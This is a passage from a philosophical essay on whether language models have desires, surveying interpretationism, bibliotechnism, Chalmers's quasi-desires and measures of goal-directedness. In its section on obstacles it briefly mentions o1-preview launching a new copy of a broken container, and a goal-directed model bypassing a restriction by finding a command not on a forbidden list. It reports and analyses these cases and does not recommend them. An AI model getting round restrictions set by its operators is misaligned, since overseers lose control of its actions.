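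But Goldstein and Levinstein see complications. The user sets the agent's goal, and each session starts with no memory of the last. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. An agent's apparent goals might then be a mix of tendencies from its training text, later training and instructions.

The first complication is the weakest, since an employee who takes on a task only because her manager asked her to may still want to finish it. The lack of memory limits how long a desire could last but doesn't rule one out. The patchwork is more serious, because conflicting tendencies might not add up to the pursuit of any goal.

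Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related problem, instability, which may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two answers. Perhaps each session produces a new agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behavior. On the second answer, a model that contradicts itself may be lying, and then its contradictions don't show that it lacks beliefs.

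The second answer could easily end up predicting nothing, because anything a model does could be counted as an attempt to please the user. To test it, a researcher would need to know beforehand what would please a particular user, and then check whether the model did that even when the wording of the prompt suggested something else. Goldstein and Levinstein do not decide whether models have stable dispositions to act, and they call for more research on how behavior changes with the prompt.

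### Libraries and librarians

Some researchers deny that language models have desires. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares the models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), call their version of this view "bibliotechnism", which holds that models transmit human culture and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

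New sentences are an obvious difficulty for bibliotechnism, since a photocopier never writes any. Lederman and Mahowald think the view can explain them. They imagine a simple program that swaps the names in sentences and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false and perhaps new, but it is still meaningful because its words and grammar come from human writing. A language model's new sentences might inherit their meaning in a more complicated way. Recombining learned material is therefore not enough to refute bibliotechnism.

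New names are harder to explain if a language model only reproduces meaning from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for him and describe his life. It described "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model can't have taken this reference from its training text if nobody there used that name for him. On a standard theory, a speaker gives something a new name by intending to refer to it, so if the model has no intentions, the intention must come from someone else.

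They consider four candidates and find a problem with each:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might supply the intention, but models without that training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The model's creators might supply it, but then the same model would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot and meaningless ones if another built it to measure how probable sentences are.
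- The user might supply it, but the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
- The reader might supply it, but then a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet days would be speaking English.

The problem disappears if the model itself has intentions, so Lederman and Mahowald take models' use of new names as some evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. The strength of this evidence depends on how plausible it was beforehand that a model could have such states. To argue that it was plausible, they rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has desires if attributing them explains its behavior well. They consider an explanation good if it is accurate, applies in many circumstances that can be specified independently, and makes predictions that are easy to work out.

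An apple's desire to fall does badly by this standard, because the only evidence for the desire is the fall itself. A friend's desire for coffee does well because it predicts that she will buy a cup, stop after several and probably want another tomorrow, which nobody could work out from the physics of her atoms. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the behavior of language models is often more like the friend's. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model adds, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. If we assume the model believes this, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything, such predictions would fail and interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs.

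Lederman and Mahowald say that treating ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, as a lookup table predicts its behavior better, including its mistakes. ELIZA therefore fails the test, even if it fools someone for an hour. By this standard, retrieval matters only when knowing about it improves an observer's predictions.

Someone who rejects interpretationism can resist the argument from new names. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they think language models can't plausibly have them and conclude that the models' words mean nothing. The Starlight example can't settle this dispute, because one side infers an intention from the name's apparent meaning, while the other infers from the lack of an intention that the name only appears to have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have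 some sympathy for the compromise that most of a model's text is meaningful but its new names are not.

### Quasi-desires

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to discuss what models do without first settling this dispute. He says that a system has a quasi-desire for something if its behavior can be interpreted, by an appropriate method, as that of a system that desires it. An interpretationist would call this a desire, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, and he leaves open whether any quasi-desire is also a desire. In the abstract of his Selfridge Lecture at Lehigh University, he describes language models as "at least quasi-agents".

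If a model quasi-desires to get a program running and quasi-believes that changing the port will do it, an observer can expect it to change the port. People who disagree about whether the model really wants anything can still agree on this prediction. They can also agree that the model has a quasi-desire without knowing whether it retrieved its routine or worked it out, because quasi-desires are defined by behavior alone.

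This neutrality makes quasi-desires easy to have. Chalmers accepts this, and accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. So showing that a language model has a quasi-desire doesn't show that it is any closer to wanting something than the vacuum cleaner is. Critics also object that a prompt, such as an instruction to play a villain, can reverse a model's apparent values, and that a state so easily reversed is of little use in explaining behavior. Chalmers answers that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behavior, and that current models have one.

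### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measurement could objectively establish what an agent's goal is. One measure they criticize, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores an agent by how well an observer can predict its choices by assuming it has a certain goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching it, and one that wanders at random gets the minimum.

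If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and the mouse scores zero however hard it searches. Janet would get the same score if she searched an empty kitchen for a mango. An observer could avoid this problem by testing the agent in many mazes. Another approach, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is to measure what an agent can do and then check how far it uses those abilities for the task. This helps to distinguish an agent that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't get it.

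Rajcic and Søgaard think a deeper problem would remain, because an observer can always describe a goal more or less specifically. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger, and its run through the maze is consistent with all of these. Likewise, the model at port 8080 may be trying to start the program, pass a test, satisfy the user or simply finish its answer.

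They also doubt that looking inside an agent would help. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about goals, since a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't pursue anything. It also conflicts with the interventions on the Sokoban agent, where researchers found internal plans and redirected the agent by changing them.

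The point about fine and coarse descriptions is much stronger, but it applies to people as well. We may be unable to say whether Janet wants a mango, a ripe mango or something sweet, but she still wants a mango more than a beer. Experiments can also rule out some descriptions. If a test can pass without the program starting, a model that stops work as soon as the test passes was probably not trying to start the program. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement reveals only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but once an observer has chosen a description, how well it fits doesn't depend on her.

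### From "retrieved" to "not wanted"

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) describes what it calls the "just an X" fallacy. A critic commits it by concluding that language models are just autocomplete because they continue text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a model that retrieves a routine may also be doing something else, such as choosing that routine because it would work.

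A skeptic can strengthen the argument by adding that retrieval fully explains what the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that the skeptic begs the question if she excludes understanding and other mental abilities from what she has to explain. This is a fair reply to a sweeping claim about all language models. But in a single case, a skeptic can make the testable claim that a particular phrase triggers a particular routine whether or not the routine would help.

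Suppose the model has read a file which says that a monitoring program restarts the process on port 8080 whenever anyone stops it. Stopping the process would then be useless. The model might do one of the following:

- It recalls a whole answer. The error message appears, and the model types the command that usually comes next.
- A surface cue triggers a routine. The words "address already in use" set off a familiar series of steps, in which the model finds the process, stops it and starts its own program. It does this although the file says the process will come straight back.
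- It selects a routine for its expected result. It considers the same steps, expects from the file that they would fail, and changes its own program's port, which it also knows how to do.

In all three cases, the model has learned everything it does, but its expectations about what will happen affect its behavior only in the last. Similarly, the traveler takes her detour because the bridge is closed and she knows the other road leads home. A driver who sets out for the beach but turns toward her office at the usual junction is more like the model that follows the cue. An agent can retrieve a means from memory and still be doing means-end reasoning, because that depends on why it uses the means now.

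Theories of desire differ on the three cases. The table includes representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss alongside interpretationism. According to representationalism, desiring something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behavior.

| Position | Recalled answer | Routine triggered by a surface cue | Routine selected for its expected result |
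|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Depends on the model's wider behavior | Depends on wider behavior, but useless steps count against a desire | Depends on wider behavior, and suitable steps count in favor |
| Chalmers's definition | The same test, but only for a quasi-desire | The same | The same |
| Representationalism | No sign of a desire, unless a state representing the goal prompted the recall | No sign of a desire | A desire, if a state representing the goal guides the selection |
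| Wanting requires online means-end computation | Not enough for wanting | Not enough for wanting | Meets the requirement |
| Rajcic and Søgaard | No objective answer | No objective answer, though a goal predicts the act poorly | No objective answer, though a goal predicts the act well |

None of these positions justifies inferring that a model doesn't want something just because it retrieved the routine it used. Even someone who thinks wanting requires online computation can accept that the model wants something in the third case, where it works out which of its learned routines would succeed. The inference is more reasonable when a cue alone explains the act, but even then it shows only that no desire produced that act, since the driver who turns toward her office still wants to go to the beach.

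A mistake doesn't prove that a cue controlled the model's behavior, either. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind, since children and adults often make odd mistakes. A model that had never seen the file might stop the process because it wanted the program to start and falsely believed that this would work. The useless command is evidence that a cue controlled the behavior only if the model had the information in the file and could use it.

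An internal state can also set off a learned routine, as hunger does in an animal. This case falls between responding to a surface cue and selecting a routine, and models may have something similar. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss function vectors, internal patterns that a model forms from a few worked examples of a task and that cause it to perform the task on a new one. A philosopher named Williams argues that they meet some of the conditions for being intentions. A function vector might trigger a suitable routine without the model forecasting its result. A representationalist could count such a state as a desire if it also represented an outcome and redirected many different acts toward it, but someone who thinks wanting requires online computation could not.

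### Predicting what happens at the next obstacle

The distinction matters most when a model meets an obstacle that nobody has tested. If the traveler takes the detour because it leads home, an observer can predict that she will try the train when a flood closes both roads. The observer should instead expect her to follow her usual route until the flood stops her if she only turns where she usually turns.

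Suppose an administrator stops the model from changing its port. If the model selects routines for their results, it will probably look for another way to start the program, perhaps one the administrator never thought of, as o1-preview did when it launched a new copy of the broken container. Knowing its goal then helps predict its behavior even when nobody can predict the exact steps. If the error message instead triggers whatever usually follows it in the training text, that text is a better guide to what the model will do. The model may repeat the command that failed, or ask for administrator rights because people often do that after a refusal.

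A model that follows cues might stop an important process because it was using a familiar port. A model that pursues a goal might avoid that mistake but bypass a restriction that was there for a good reason. A list of forbidden commands would contain the first model better than the second, which could look for a command that isn't on the list.

Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly optimistic that researchers will find out which states guide a model, because they can inspect everything inside it. Friedman and Duede answer that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether it has desires. They compare believing a claim with merely accepting it as good enough to act on. A probe may not distinguish the two, but acceptance, unlike belief, should change with the practical stakes, so researchers need to see what the system does as the stakes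 vary. Similarly, to find out whether an internal state represents a goal or only responds to a phrase, researchers have to keep the phrase the same and change what the routine would achieve. Access to the internals makes this test more informative, because researchers can observe or alter the state while the situation changes.

### One lasting goal or many prompted ones

Even if a model selects its routines for their results, its goal may last only as long as the conversation. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gave an early version of this idea. It argues that a language model starts out not committed to any particular set of beliefs. The text it receives then constrains the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, and the model continues as that author might. A prompt about chess and a prompt about poetry would therefore produce different desires from the same weights.

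Chalmers similarly argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the thread of memory that runs through one conversation. He rejects the view that they are talking to the model in the abstract or to a particular computer, since different computers may handle successive messages. If he is right, "What does this model want?" may have no single answer, just as people with the same education don't all want the same things.

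Some agents have goals that could outlast a conversation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with other software and store their beliefs and desires as English sentences. It concludes that, according to a wide range of theories, such agents can have desires. A stored sentence such as "I want to organize a party" could affect whom the agent calls, what it buys and what it does if the hall it wants is already booked. Deleting the sentence might end all of these efforts at once. The sentence resembles the planning robot's destination entry, provided the agent consults it when acting.

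Whether a model has one goal or many affects how far an observer can generalize from its behavior. Watching it play chess reveals little about what it will do as a programmer if each session has a separate goal, but the evidence carries over if it always wants to please the user. An experimenter could test this with a chess game in which the user mentions that her young son has taken over and will be miserable if he loses. A model whose only goal is to win should play on as before, while one that wants to please her should start to make mistakes. A single game would prove little, because the model may have learned from stories that kind adults let children win. The experimenter would need many situations in which winning conflicts with pleasing the user.

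If prompts do bring up a model's goals, it may retrieve those goals too. That wouldn't make them any less its own while they lasted. The smell of a bakery can make someone want bread when she wasn't thinking about food. A cue triggered her desire, but she may still cross the road to buy bread and, if the bakery is shut, walk on to the next one.
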